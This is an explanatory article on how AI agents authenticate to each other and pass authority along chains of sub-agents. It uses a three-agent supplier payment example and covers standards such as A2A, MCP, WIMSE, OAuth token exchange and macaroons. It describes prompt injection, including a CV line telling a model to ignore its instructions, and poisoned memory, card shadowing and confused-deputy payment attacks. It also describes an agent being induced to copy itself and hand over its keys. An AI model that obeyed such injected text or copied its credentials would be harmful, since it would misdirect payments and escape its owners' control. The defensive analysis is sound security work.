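# Authentication between AI agents and sub-agents, and the spread of poisoned memory

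## What passes between an agent and its sub-agents?

An AI agent is a program that repeatedly calls a large language model, uses tools such as databases, search engines and payment systems, and acts on the results until a task ends. Many systems now divide a task among several agents, with one agent handing part of the work to another and acting on what comes back. An agent that receives a request or an answer needs to establish which program sent it and what that program is allowed to do. The content may still be false even when the sender's identity is genuine. Agents often keep notes from one session to the next, and if an attacker plants a false note in one agent's memory, that agent may pass the falsehood on to every agent that relies on it. Researchers call this planting of false notes memory poisoning.

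### Agents, callers and sub-agents

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic loop an agent runs. Engineers from AWS, OpenAI, Okta and three other companies wrote it for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. It is a draft in progress, not a standard. The loop starts with a request from a user or another program. The agent sends the model its context, which is everything the model reads at that step: the request, the developers' standing instructions (the system prompt), descriptions of the available tools and the results of earlier tool calls. The model returns output that selects a tool. The agent's program then invokes the tool and adds the result to the context, and the loop repeats until the task is complete.

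The tool an agent calls may itself be an agent. The agent that hands over the work is the calling agent, and the one that does it is the sub-agent. A calling agent that coordinates several sub-agents is an orchestrator. Sub-agents can call their own sub-agents, so the calls can form a long chain.

A local sub-agent runs inside the calling agent's own program, which starts a second loop of model calls with a fresh context, often on the same model. The calling agent's developers also wrote the sub-agent's instructions and chose its tools, and they can log every step. The two agents can share a model without sharing permissions. Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that tasks on one model can differ in both identity and authority.

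A remote sub-agent runs on another server, and another organisation often operates it. Jones and Blount (2026) explain in *Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem* that such an agent may reason over private context and call several internal tools, while the caller needs only a stable contract for assigning work and following the result. Ghumare (2026) states in a developer's guide, *A2A v1.0*, that the caller does not get the other agent's tools, memory, model or plan. This makes it easy to connect agents from different companies, but it also prevents the caller from seeing which records an answer came from unless the reply includes them.

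Two open standards cover most of these exchanges. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an AI application to tools and data, such as files, databases and search engines. Under the design principles in MCP's *Architecture* (2026), the application keeps the full conversation to itself and passes each tool server only the information that server needs.

Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol Google published in April 2025, lets one independent agent hand work to another. The remote agent publishes an Agent Card, a file that lists what the agent does, where to reach it and how to authenticate to it. The caller can track longer work as a task with its own identifier and status.

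Jones and Blount note that the same system can offer both interfaces. What looks to a calling agent like an ordinary tool may therefore be a sub-agent with its own memory. Figures on adoption come from the standards' backers. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of MCP's development kits, and Ghumare counts more than 150 organisations supporting A2A. Neither figure is good evidence of how many agents delegate work to one another.

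### A payment by three agents

A company might leave routine purchases to three agents. The purchasing agent receives requests from employees and coordinates the work. The supplier-records agent answers questions about suppliers, including their payment terms and bank accounts. It has persistent memory, so what it stores about a supplier in one session is available in later ones. Only the payment agent can instruct the company's bank to transfer money.

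An employee asks the purchasing agent to pay a 4,000-euro invoice from a packaging supplier. The purchasing agent asks the supplier-records agent for the supplier's bank account and payment terms. The supplier-records agent replies from its memory with an account number and a note that payment is due within thirty days. The purchasing agent then sends the payment agent the amount, account number and invoice number. The payment agent checks that the purchasing agent may order a payment of this size, sends the transfer and returns a confirmation, which the purchasing agent passes to the employee.

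Both sub-agents are downstream of the purchasing agent. "Downstream" here means further from the user in the chain of calls, so a downstream agent's results flow back up to its caller. Some papers instead use the word for whichever agent reads an output. In the example, the account number passes from one sub-agent up to the purchasing agent and then down to the other sub-agent, although the two sub-agents never communicate directly.

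### One delegated call, step by step

The call to the supplier-records agent begins with a task description, which the purchasing agent's model writes, typically in ordinary prose such as "Find the current bank account and payment terms for this supplier." Under A2A, the program wraps the text in a message, which can also carry a file, a web link or structured data. The sub-agent has to find anything the description leaves out or do without it.

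The program then attaches credentials, which let the receiver check who is calling. These travel separately from the task description. In the web requests that Ghumare prints in the second part of the guide, the header contains the access token, a data object that specifies what its holder may do, and the body contains the text for the remote agent. The separation is meant to keep the agent's credentials away from the language model. Kasselman and colleagues require that the model never have access to them, because a model that cannot read credentials cannot disclose them in response to hostile text. The receiver verifies the caller's identity first and then decides whether the caller may make this request.

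If both checks succeed, the supplier-records agent assembles its own context from its system prompt, its tool descriptions and the task description. This context does not include the purchasing agent's conversation with the employee, except for whatever the purchasing agent copied into the message.

The supplier-records agent also searches its memory. Memory systems commonly select entries by keyword, by similarity of meaning or by following links in a graph of stored facts, as Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents*. The model reads only the entries that the search returns, so an accurate entry that the search misses has no effect on the answer.

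If the memory holds nothing suitable, the model can call tools, for instance to query the company's accounting database, and each result goes into the context. One of these tools may be another agent, which goes through the same sequence. If the sub-agent needs more information or further authorization, an A2A task can pause until the caller responds.

The supplier-records agent may write to its memory, for example to store a new payment term from the database or a note that the purchasing agent asked about this supplier. No user has to request this. Lin and colleagues say that the sources of memory writes include explicit instructions, automatic summaries of dialogue, observations of the environment and entries from other agents.

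The sub-agent then sends its reply to the caller. For a simple request, the reply can be a direct message. For longer work, it is an artifact, A2A's term for a task's output, and the task's status changes to "completed". This status means only that the sub-agent finished, so the account number could still be wrong.

Finally, the purchasing agent's program adds the reply to the purchasing agent's context, next to the system prompt and the employee's request. The model reads all of it together and produces the next step, in this case the call to the payment agent. Nothing so far has checked the account number against a second record, and a developer who wants that check has to build it. The purchasing agent may also keep a copy of the number for the next invoice. This creates another problem, because a cached result can survive after an agent has lost access to the source, as Zhou and Zhang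 observe. Similarly, a sub-agent can keep working after its caller has changed the plan.

### Context, memory and summaries

During such a call, the same sentence can be in several places, and its location determines which agents can read it and for how long. Text in the context lasts only as long as the session. Lin and colleagues argue that a context window of any size does not by itself retain anything for later sessions. They therefore reject some developers' hope that larger windows, which let a model read more text at once, will make memory unnecessary.

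Persistent memory does carry over. It is private when only one agent can read and write it, like the supplier-records agent's notes, and shared when more than one can. If the company gave the payment agent access to the same notes, an entry the supplier-records agent wrote on Monday could enter the payment agent's context on Friday without any message between the two.

An agent's memory can become misleading without an attacker, because a summary is new text and its wording can differ from the original. Agents write summaries to shorten a long conversation, fill a memory or answer a caller. An employee's remark that a supplier "might be changing banks" can end up in memory as the statement that the supplier has changed banks. Lin and colleagues warn that even a fully authorized summarizer can turn a tentative claim into an apparent fact. They cite an experiment by Mao and colleagues in which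 a user made a claim in one session and the researchers tested the agent in a new one. The claim sometimes appeared in the agents' stored notes with more certainty than the user had expressed. When the researchers edited the notes, the agents relied on the claim less.

### Why a model can mistake data for instructions

All this text reaches a language model, which cannot reliably separate instructions from information. In a prompt injection, the model wrongly treats text in the data as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruitment system that asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. The model can treat this line as a command even though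 the candidate has no access to the system.

SQL injection is an older example of a similar problem. An attacker types a database command into a field that a program expects to contain ordinary data, such as a name. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the data separately so that the database never interprets the data as a command. David C argues that language models have no equivalent. A model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word, unrelated to the access tokens that carry permissions) from all the text so far, and this process makes no inherent distinction between instructions and other text.

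Developers label the parts of a model's context as system prompt, user request or tool output, and they train models to give the labels different weight. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes labels and delimiters as useful engineering practice that does not create a hard security boundary. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) describes a model's input as one continuous stream of tokens, labels included, and cites earlier studies in which moving instructions from one role to another often left the output unchanged.

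*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) offers a mathematical proof that attacks cannot be completely prevented in models that convert instructions and data into the same numerical space without an enforced separation between them. Even if the proof holds, it rules out a guarantee only for that family of designs, and it gives no estimate of how often an attack succeeds against a well-defended model. David C advises reducing the likelihood and impact of attacks, and keeping language models out of systems that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

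When the purchasing agent asks another agent for an account number, the reply is text, and any sentence in it can influence the model as an instruction would. The risk can arise before the first task, because text from an Agent Card may enter the calling model's context. Ghumare reports a warning from the security company Palo Alto Networks that a card's descriptions and example prompts can carry injected instructions.

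### Identity, permission and truth

Authentication establishes who is calling or answering, and authorization determines what that party may do or see. The payment agent authenticates the purchasing agent by verifying that the order comes from that program, and it applies an authorization rule to check whether the purchasing agent may order a transfer of 4,000 euros. What a party is authorized to do can differ from one step to the next. Zhou and Zhang note, for instance, that permission to read a document need not include permission to send it to anyone else.

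They also separate information that influences a decision from the authority to make it. A document may supply facts for a report, and a trusted directory may supply evidence of who should receive it, but neither authorizes a further disclosure merely because its text is in an agent's context. A language model reads facts, evidence and approvals in a single stream, so the surrounding program must track which is which.

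A message can pass checks on identity and permission and still contain false information. Suppose someone mistyped one digit of the packaging supplier's account number when the supplier-records agent first stored it. The supplier-records agent proves its identity, and the purchasing agent is allowed to ask for the number. The payment agent then receives a valid order from a caller it recognises, for an amount within the limit, and sends the money to the wrong account.

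## How does an agent prove who it is?

The payment agent sent the 4,000 euros because it recognised the caller that ordered the payment. A name is not enough to identify a program over a network, because any program can send any name. The caller has to supply evidence that an impostor could not produce, usually without a person present to type a password or approve a login.

### Identifiers and credentials

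An identifier is an agent's name, and the agent uses a credential to prove that the name is its own. Kasselman and colleagues treat an agent as a workload, which is a running program such as a web service or a nightly billing job, and take both identifiers and credentials from existing workload standards. Each agent should have exactly one identifier, which should stay the same for as long as the identity exists so that permissions and logs can refer to it.

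Two related efforts define such identifiers. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is already in wide use. WIMSE (Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments) is an IETF working group writing a more general standard, and SPIFFE identifiers fit its model. A SPIFFE identifier has a trust domain, the organisation or system that issues the names, and a path within that domain. The supplier-records agent might have the company as its trust domain and "finance/supplier-records" as its path.

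The credential ties this name to a pair of cryptographic keys. The agent keeps the private key secret and signs data with it. Anyone with the matching public key can use it to check signatures but not to create them. An issuer the receiver already trusts signs a statement that this public key belongs to this identifier. In WIMSE, the statement is either a certificate, which the agent presents when it opens a connection, or a Workload Identity Token, which it sends with individual messages. Neither needs to be secret, because an attacker who copies, for example, the supplier-records agent's certificate learns its name and public key but cannot sign anything as that agent.

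SPIFFE also has a format without this protection, the JWT-SVID. It is a bearer credential, so it works for anyone who presents it.

### How a program obtains its credential

A newly started agent has to obtain a credential. In a SPIFFE system, a provisioning component collects facts about the agent and where it runs. These can include the cloud account, the configuration, evidence from security hardware, and a measurement of the agent's software that changes if anyone alters the code. If the facts satisfy the organisation's policy, the component binds the agent to an identifier and issues a credential with a fresh key pair. It repeats the process before the credential expires, so an agent that no longer satisfies the policy stops receiving new credentials.

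Expiry removes much of the need to revoke credentials. If an attacker steals a one-hour credential and its private key twenty minutes after issue, they can use it for only forty minutes. *A Trust and Authentication Framework for Cross-Domain Agent-to-Agent Communications* (King, Ramdhany and Liu, 2026), another IETF draft, recommends credentials that last hours or days rather than months or years.

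Kasselman and colleagues let each organisation decide which facts to check. The choice matters because a measurement of the installed software does not cover the text an agent reads while it works. An agent with a false account number in its memory still runs the same code, so its credential renews on schedule.

Many developers instead use a static API key, a long string that the program sends with every request. Kasselman and colleagues call static keys an antipattern for agent identity. Anyone who copies the string can use it, because the sender does not have to prove possession of a private key. If five agents share a key, the receiver cannot tell from the key which one sent a request. Keys also tend to stay in use for a long time, because replacing one means updating every program that uses it.

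Many agents seem to use shared or borrowed credentials. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites figures in which 45.6 percent of organisations run agents on shared API keys and only 21.9 percent treat agents as having identities of their own. Other organisations let agents use credentials made for people. These second-hand figures describe how organisations set up their agents, not how many agent servers answer callers that present no credential, which only a scan of the servers could measure.

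### Mutual TLS

TLS is the protocol that encrypts ordinary web traffic. Normally only the server proves its identity, as when a browser checks a bank's certificate. In mutual TLS the caller does so as well. When the purchasing agent calls the payment agent, the exchange runs roughly like this:

1. The purchasing agent opens a connection, and the two programs agree on encryption keys for this connection only.
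2. The payment agent sends its certificate and uses its private key to sign a record of the exchange so far.
3. The purchasing agent checks that a trusted issuer signed the certificate, that the certificate is current and names the payment agent, and that the signature on the exchange matches the public key in the certificate.
4. The purchasing agent sends its own certificate and signature, and the payment agent makes the same checks.
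5. From then on, both programs encrypt what they send, and each can detect any change made on the way.

This proves that the program at the other end of the connection controls the private key for the name in its certificate. An attacker who records the exchange cannot reuse the signatures later, because they cover values that the two programs chose for this connection.

The certificate proves the caller's identity only to whatever is at the other end of the connection. Large systems often put a proxy, a load balancer or an API gateway in front of a service, and these commonly end the TLS session and open a new one to the service behind them. The payment agent then receives the proxy's certificate instead of the purchasing agent's. The proxy can pass on the purchasing agent's name in a header, but the payment agent has to trust the proxy because it has no proof from the caller. Serverless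 platforms, which start a program only when a request arrives, can hide the caller's identity in a similar way.

Calls between companies are especially likely to pass through such a point. King and colleagues put a gateway at the edge of each organisation to enforce its policies, with mutual authentication on both sides. This secures each link in the route, but the agents at the two ends never check each other's certificates directly.

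### Signed messages

An agent can instead attach its proof to the message, so that the proof still works if the connection changes. WIMSE has two ways to do this, both of which rely on the Workload Identity Token, which contains the agent's public key and the issuer's signature.

In the first, the purchasing agent also creates a short-lived workload proof token and signs it with its private key. The proof token names the intended receiver and contains an expiry time, a unique number and a hash (a short fingerprint computed from data) of the identity token. The payment agent checks the issuer's signature on the identity token, then uses the public key in that token to check the signature on the proof token. It then checks that the proof token names the payment agent as receiver, has not expired and matches the identity token.

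This shows that the holder of the private key recently made a proof for this receiver, but it may show less about the request itself. Kasselman and colleagues list the typical contents of a proof token, which can include hashes of related tokens but not a hash of the message body. If a token has only those fields, a compromised proxy could change the account number in the body and the proof would still be valid.

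HTTP message signatures, the second method, deal with this more directly. The purchasing agent signs selected parts of the web request, including a digest of the content, so changing one digit of the account number makes the signature invalid. Anything left unsigned can still be changed. Kasselman and colleagues point out that the request target component usually covers only the path and query, such as "/payments?currency=EUR", not the server's name. Unless the sender also signs the server's name, an attacker could redirect the request to another server that accepts the same path.

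WIMSE's profile makes signing the response optional. For the purchasing agent, a signed response may matter more than a signed request, because the supplier's account number arrives in the response. If the supplier-records agent doesn't sign it, the purchasing agent can verify only the last connection the response came through.

Both methods are also open to replay. Someone who copies a signed message, say from a log, can send it again, and every signature in it will still be genuine. A replayed payment order could send the 4,000 euros twice. Mutual TLS resists this because its proof is tied to one connection, whereas a signed message is not inherently tied to any connection. Receivers therefore accept each proof only for a short time, check that it was meant for them, and record its unique number so they can reject copies. A receiver that runs on several servers has to share that record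 among them, or an attacker can replay the message to a server that hasn't received it.

### Keeping credentials away from the model

The language model must never see a credential, so the program does all the signing. A key in the model's context could end up wherever that context is copied, such as a log, a summary, a memory entry or another agent's task description. Credentials can also leak when a task under the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* pauses for further authorization. Under the specification, the resulting credential should normally go directly to the agent that needs it over a separate secure channel. If it is sent in the messages instead, every agent along the chain may be able to read it, so the specification recommends encrypting it for the requesting agent and making it unusable by the others.

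A misled model can still use a credential indirectly. If hostile text causes the purchasing agent's model to order a payment, the program will sign that order like any other.

### Sub-agents inside one process

Workload identity applies to a running program, so it normally doesn't distinguish local sub-agents from their caller, because they run inside the caller's program. Suppose the developers of the supplier-records agent divide it into two loops of model calls, one that reads suppliers' websites and one that queries the accounting database. The provisioning component treats both loops as a single process and normally issues it one identity and one private key. Both loops send their requests under that identity, so every receiver gives them the same permissions.

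The logs have the same gap. If someone later finds a strange query in the database's log, the entry will show that the supplier-records agent sent it, but not whether it came from the loop that had just read an outside website. An investigator looking for a prompt injection would want to know that. Kasselman and colleagues list the minimum contents of an audit record, including the agent's identifier, the user it acts for, the resource, the action, the time and a number that links related requests. All of these can be correct without identifying the loop.

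*SAGA* (Syros, Suri and colleagues, 2025), a proposed security architecture for agents, describes a hostile version of this problem. An attacker instructs an agent to copy itself, and the original gives the unregistered copy its keys and access tokens. A receiver that checks only keys and tokens cannot tell the two apart. Developers deliberately set up ordinary local sub-agents in much the same way, with the parent agent's credentials.

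The most reliable remedy is to run each sub-agent as a separate program with its own identifier. This means starting more processes and managing more credentials, which is considerable overhead for a sub-agent that exists for only a few seconds. A shared program can also hold a separate credential for each sub-agent and attach the right one to each request. Receivers can then log the sub-agents separately and give them different permissions, but they rely on the program to attach the right credential, since all the private keys are in the same process. At a minimum, the program can record in its own log which sub-agent made each request. This helps an investigator who can trust the log, but the database still cannot refuse one sub-agent and accept the other.

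### Agent Cards and their signatures

Before any of these checks, the calling agent has to know where to send its request and what kind of credential to include. In A2A it learns both from the Agent Card, so a false card can undermine every later step.

The card declares one or more security schemes. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a reference for the protocol's data formats, lists five: API keys, standard HTTP authentication, OAuth 2.0 (a common system for issuing access tokens), OpenID Connect (which adds login information to OAuth) and mutual TLS. A card can set stricter requirements for a particular skill. The caller obtains the credential outside A2A and sends it with every request.

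A2A therefore leaves the strength of authentication to whoever runs the agent. It allows API keys, despite the objections of Kasselman and colleagues. Google Cloud marks the agent card's name, description and skills as required fields, but not its security schemes. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* requires a server to authenticate every request according to its declared requirements, so the obligation is weak if the server declares none.

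A card travels over the network like any other file. Ghumare describes an attack called shadowing, in which someone copies a trusted agent's card and changes only the address. An ordinary TLS check does not catch this, because the attacker can hold a valid certificate for the false address, and the check confirms only that the caller has reached the server named in the card. *Card Signing*, part of the documentation for the agent-building framework AG2, adds that a substituted card could also drop an authentication requirement or advertise abilities that the real agent lacks.

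The publisher can guard against this by signing the card. Reordering the fields or adding spaces would change the signature without changing the card's content, so A2A prescribes a standard form. The publisher removes the signature field and certain default values, sorts the remaining fields, strips out unnecessary spaces and signs the result. The caller converts the card it received to the same form, obtains the public key and checks the signature. Any change to the address or the security schemes makes the check fail.

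A caller can safely rely on a signed card only if it already knows which keys or web domain belong to the real publisher, for example from its own store of trusted keys. This is because A2A allows the signature's header to link to the publisher's keys. An attacker can write a false card, sign it with their own key and link to that key, and the signature will verify. Ghumare notes that verifying a signature and deciding whether to delegate work to the organisation behind it are separate steps.

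Even a correctly signed card contains only the publisher's own claims. A supplier-records agent could publish such a card promising "verified bank details" without having verified any. Many callers may never check a signature, since signing is optional in A2A. In AG2, developers have to turn on card signing and verification separately.

### SAGA and control over who may call

Certificates and signed cards let an agent identify a caller, but they don't determine which callers it should accept. Syros and colleagues at Northeastern University designed SAGA to let an agent's owner make that decision and to limit how long each permission lasts. They intended it for agents on people's own devices, such as a calendar agent that arranges meetings with other people's calendar agents.

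SAGA relies on a central service called the Provider. To register his calendar agent, Bob first proves to the Provider that he is a real person, through an outside identity service. He then signs the agent's address and public keys and submits them with a contact policy. The policy sets which agents may make contact and how many one-time keys each can have. A rule might admit any email agent from a particular company and allow it ten keys. If several rules match a caller, the most specific one applies.

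When Alice's agent wants to reach Bob's, it asks the Provider. The Provider checks Bob's policy and, if it allows the contact, returns the agent's details with a single one-time public key. Alice's agent verifies Bob's signatures on these and opens a mutual TLS connection to his agent. The two agents then use a Diffie–Hellman exchange, a standard method by which two parties can compute the same secret without sending it. Let *p* be a large prime number and *g* a number both sides know. Alice's agent has a long-term secret *x* and a public key *g*^*x* mod *p*. Bob's agent has a one-time secret *y* and a public key *g*^*y* mod *p*. Each side raises the other's public key to the power of its own secret:

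(*g*^*y*)^*x* mod *p* = (*g*^*x*)^*y* mod *p* = *g*^(*xy*) mod *p*

An eavesdropper who sees both public keys has no known practical way to compute this result if *p* is large enough.

The agents derive an encryption key from the shared secret. Bob's agent uses it to encrypt an access token, which contains a random number, its issue and expiry times, a maximum number of requests and the public key of Alice's agent. Alice's agent attaches the token to each request. Bob's agent checks that it issued the token to her agent, that the token is still valid and that the request limit has not been reached. The Provider is not involved in these requests, and Alice's agent contacts it again only when it needs another token.

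Bob can use these settings to trade speed for safety. With an allowance of fifteen keys and twenty requests per token, Alice's agent could send at most 300 requests before Bob had to extend the allowance, and it would contact the Provider once every twenty requests. Allowing more requests per token means contacting the Provider less often, but it also gives an attacker who takes over Alice's agent more requests to misuse. If Bob changes his policy to block her agent, the Provider stops handing out keys, but a token already in use can remain valid until it expires or reaches its limit, unless Bob's agent discards it.

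Syros and colleagues tested a working version on scheduling meetings, submitting expense reports and writing documents together. They ran agents in different parts of the world, with models both on the device and in the cloud, and reported "minimal performance overhead" and no effect on how well the agents did their tasks. That is plausible, since a few cryptographic operations take far less time than generating an answer with a language model. Their case for security rests instead on an analysis of how the protocol responds to particular attacks, and that analysis depends on its assumptions.

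SAGA's largest assumption is that the Provider follows the protocol, though it may try to learn who contacts whom. *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries* (2026) describes the Provider as both the registry of agents and the enforcer of contact policies. An attacker who controlled the Provider could therefore give one-time keys to agents that Bob had excluded. SAGA also assumes that attackers cannot register agents in another person's name and that every agent has a public internet address, which many home and company networks do not give their devices.

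### Do agents need a new kind of identity?

Kasselman and colleagues think that existing standards, with some extensions, can establish an agent's identity. They warn that separate efforts to invent new ways of identifying agents waste work and produce incompatible systems. A2A's designers take a similar view and treat agents as standard enterprise applications.

Otsuka and colleagues disagree, arguing that identity for agents has to start from first principles because agents differ from people in basic ways. Anyone with a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) can run many copies of it at once. The same input can produce different outputs, and an agent may remember nothing from one session to the next. An agent also has no legal standing of its own.

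This is a good argument against giving agents the logins that people use. It is weaker against SPIFFE and WIMSE, which don't assume that a person is logging in. Ordinary web services also run as thousands of identical copies, and workload identity handles them. Otsuka and colleagues rate SPIFFE and WIMSE as production-ready and describe authentication as the most mature part of the field. They are much more critical of how authority passes along a chain of agents. They also object, correctly, that a credential can verify what an agent is without guaranteeing what it will do, but a new credential format would have the same limitation.

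The case for new identity systems is stronger when agents from different organisations interact. AGNTCY, a project that builds identity services for agents, describes the usual procedure in *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control*. To let an agent call a partner's agent, someone registers the caller with the partner, exchanges a secret and keeps it up to date. With twenty agents and thirty partners, that could mean 600 registrations.

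AGNTCY's alternative uses decentralised identifiers and verifiable credentials. A decentralised identifier is a name that leads to the holder's public keys without depending on one central issuer. A verifiable credential is a statement signed by an issuer, in a standard format that anyone can check. AGNTCY issues each agent a credential called an Agent Badge, which can contain its complete A2A Agent Card. A company that has never dealt with the agent can verify who issued the badge and that nobody has altered it, but must still decide whether to trust the issuer, as AGNTCY acknowledges.

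Existing web standards are moving towards the same goal. A draft called Client ID Metadata Documents lets a program use a web address as its identifier and publish its public keys there, so that a partner can look them up without registering the program beforehand. The July 2026 revision of MCP already recommends this when the two sides have no prior registration. The two approaches also overlap, because an AGNTCY identifier can be based on an account with a conventional identity provider such as Okta or Microsoft.

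King and colleagues allow an agent's identifier to be an ordinary web-style name or a decentralised one, and its credential to be a certificate, a signed token or a verifiable credential. In every case, they require that a trusted issuer sign the credential, that it expire, and that the agent prove it holds the private key. They are sceptical of a single identity scheme for all agents, because someone would have to govern the names and distribute the keys that everyone trusts. They advise organisations instead to manage names within their own domains and agree explicitly on which other domains to trust.

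## How is authority handed down without growing?

After the payment agent verifies that a request came from the purchasing agent, it must still check what the purchasing agent may order and for whom. This authority comes from the employee who asked for the purchase. Each agent between the employee and the bank should receive only the authority its part of the task requires, and no agent should be able to pass on more than it received.

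### What an access token contains

OAuth 2.0 lets a user give a program limited access to a service without sharing a password. In the procedure that Kasselman and colleagues recommend for agents, the employee logs in to an authorization server, which issues tokens, and approves the access the purchasing agent has requested. The server sends the agent a short code. The agent proves its identity with its workload credential and exchanges the code for an access token. An agent can also get a token on its own behalf, for example to run a nightly job that no employee started.

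Four fields in the token matter most. The subject is the person or system the agent acts for, here the employee. The client is the program that obtained the token, here the purchasing agent. The audience is the service that should accept the token, such as the payment agent. The scope lists short labels for the permitted kinds of action, such as "payments.create". Kasselman and colleagues require the receiving service to consider both the user and the agent, so it can refuse an agent that should not make payments even when the employee may.

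A scope label such as "payments.create" sets no limit on the amount, the supplier or the number of payments. A token can carry finer limits in other fields, but the issuer and the receiver have to agree on what those fields mean.

### Forwarded tokens and the confused deputy

The simplest way to give a sub-agent access is to forward a token the caller already has. Suppose the purchasing agent holds a token that both the payment agent and the accounting database accept. It passes the token to the supplier-records agent, which needs to look up payment terms in the database. The supplier-records agent can now also order payments. The token still names the purchasing agent as its client, so the payment agent will not detect that a different agent is using it unless it compares that name with the sender's own credential.

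Each extra copy of a token also gives an attacker another chance to steal it. Kasselman and colleagues describe an attacker who finds a token in a log or a crash report and uses it to start a new transaction for a larger amount. They call it an antipattern for a tool to forward an agent's token to the services behind it.

An attacker may not have to steal anything if they can trick a privileged program into using its authority on their behalf. Such a program is called a confused deputy. For example, a supplier cannot order payments from the company's account, but it can send an invoice to the purchasing agent, which can order them. If a hidden line in the invoice leads the agent's model to order a second transfer, the supplier has used the employee's authority. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, therefore treat prompt injection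 as a variant of the confused deputy and argue for an authorization check at every tool call instead of one broad grant at the start.

A server can also let others use its authority by accepting tokens meant for another server. Suppose the employee gives an outside calendar tool a token, and the tool's operator presents it to the payment agent. If the payment agent accepts any token from the company's authorization server, it will accept the operator's order. The 28 July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) forbids this. Its *Authorization Security Considerations* says that a client must name the target server when it requests a token, and a server must accept only tokens issued specifically for it. A server that needs to call another service must obtain a separate token and must not pass on the one it received. The rule depends partly on the authorization server, since some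 do not support binding a token to the server the client named.

The audience rule prevents a token from working at a service it wasn't issued for. It does not prevent the transfer requested by the hidden line in the invoice, because the purchasing agent orders that transfer with its own token, for the right employee and the right audience. Limiting the damage requires a token that permits less.

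### Token exchange

The payment agent sends transfers to the bank through the company's payment service, which requires a token with a different audience. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, 2020) sets out the standard way to get one. The payment agent sends the authorization server the token it received and specifies the service it needs to call and the scope it needs. It can add a second token identifying the agent that will act. The server checks the request, applies its policy and issues a new token. In one of the paper's examples, the new token is valid for one minute.

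The new token may identify only the employee. Jones calls this impersonation, because the payment service cannot tell the agent from the employee. In delegation, the token identifies both, with the agent in a field called "act", for actor. If that agent received the work from another agent, the authorization server can nest the earlier actor inside the later one:

```
{
  "sub": "employee-52",
  "aud": "payment-service",
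  "scope": "payments.create",
  "act": {
    "sub": "payment-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "purchasing-agent" }
  }
}
```

The payment agent is the current actor, and the purchasing agent is a prior one. Under the standard, the payment service must base its access decision only on the token's top-level fields and the current actor. Prior actors are "informational only", so the service can log that the purchasing agent took part, which would help an investigator, but it cannot refuse the payment on that ground. The service also has to trust the authorization server's record of the chain, because the earlier agents do not sign their own entries.

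Token exchange does not guarantee that authority shrinks either. Jones suggests narrow scopes and short lifetimes to limit abuse, but leaves the decision to the authorization server's policy. A token's "may_act" field can name the party allowed to act for the token's subject, and the server can use it to refuse an exchange by anyone else. Jones also lets each deployment decide whether the server authenticates the program requesting an exchange. Without that check, anyone who steals a token can trade it for others.

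### Transaction tokens

*Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026) proposes a token that works for only one transaction, whereas an ordinary access token usually works for many. The draft is fairly mature. It has the consensus of the IETF's OAuth working group, which plans to submit it to the IETF's steering group in December 2026.

When a request enters a company's systems, the program that receives it exchanges the incoming access token for a transaction token. A token service inside the company checks the program's identity and issues the new token, which lasts minutes or less. The token contains a unique transaction number, the user, the purpose and any details that must stay the same throughout the transaction. The draft's example is an order to buy 100 Microsoft shares. For a purchase from a supplier, the fixed details could be the action "pay", the supplier's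 number and the amount.

Each program attaches the same token, unmodified, to its calls to the next. If a compromised program in the middle raises the amount in its request, the next one can detect that the request no longer matches the token. Changing the token would invalidate its signature.

The token service may issue a replacement token that permits fewer actions than the original, but it must not widen the scope. It must refuse the request if it cannot determine the original token's scope. Lifetime is less strictly limited, since a company's policy may allow a transaction token to outlive the access token it came from.

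These rules prevent authority from growing, but they don't make it shrink at each step, because every program in the chain normally receives the same token. Like signed messages, transaction tokens can be replayed unless receivers record the tokens' transaction numbers.

A transaction token is valid only within one trust domain, so a partner company must reject it. For calls between companies, Kasselman and colleagues recommend a two-step exchange. The purchasing agent first exchanges its current token for a signed grant. It then presents the grant to the partner's authorization server, which can issue an access token for the partner's agent. If both companies' authorization servers trust the same login provider, the agent can instead begin with that provider's proof that the employee logged in, and the employee does not have to log in again.

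### Attenuation and macaroons

In all these exchanges, an authorization server decides how much authority the new token carries. Some other kinds of token make growth impossible by their construction. The property they enforce is attenuation, which Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, define as the progressive narrowing of scope along a chain of delegations. Let *S*(0) be the set of requests the user may make, and *S*(*i*) the set that the *i*-th agent in the chain may make. Attenuation requires that

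*S*(*n*) ⊆ … ⊆ *S*(2) ⊆ *S*(1) ⊆ *S*(0)

An agent may pass on all its authority or any part of it. One way to guarantee this is to let agents do nothing except add restrictions, which are conditions that a request has to meet:

*S*(*i*+1) = {requests in *S*(*i*) that meet restriction *i*+1}

Adding a restriction cannot allow any request that was not already allowed. If a careless agent adds a restriction that has no effect, the set of allowed requests stays the same.

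Macaroons are tokens that enforce this with a chain of keyed hashes. A keyed hash function such as HMAC combines a secret key with a piece of text to produce a short value. Nobody can compute the value without the key, or work back from the value to the key. The payment service keeps a secret root key *K*, gives each macaroon an identifier and computes its first signature:

sig(0) = HMAC(*K*, identifier)

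To add a restriction, the holder of the macaroon uses the current signature as the key for the next one:

sig(*i*+1) = HMAC(sig(*i*), restriction *i*+1)

The holder then passes on the identifier, the full list of restrictions and only the newest signature. An agent can therefore narrow a macaroon without contacting the payment service. To remove a restriction, the next agent would need the signature from before that restriction was added, which it never received and cannot compute. The payment service knows *K*, so it can recompute the chain and compare the result with the signature in the macaroon. If they match, it checks the request against every restriction.

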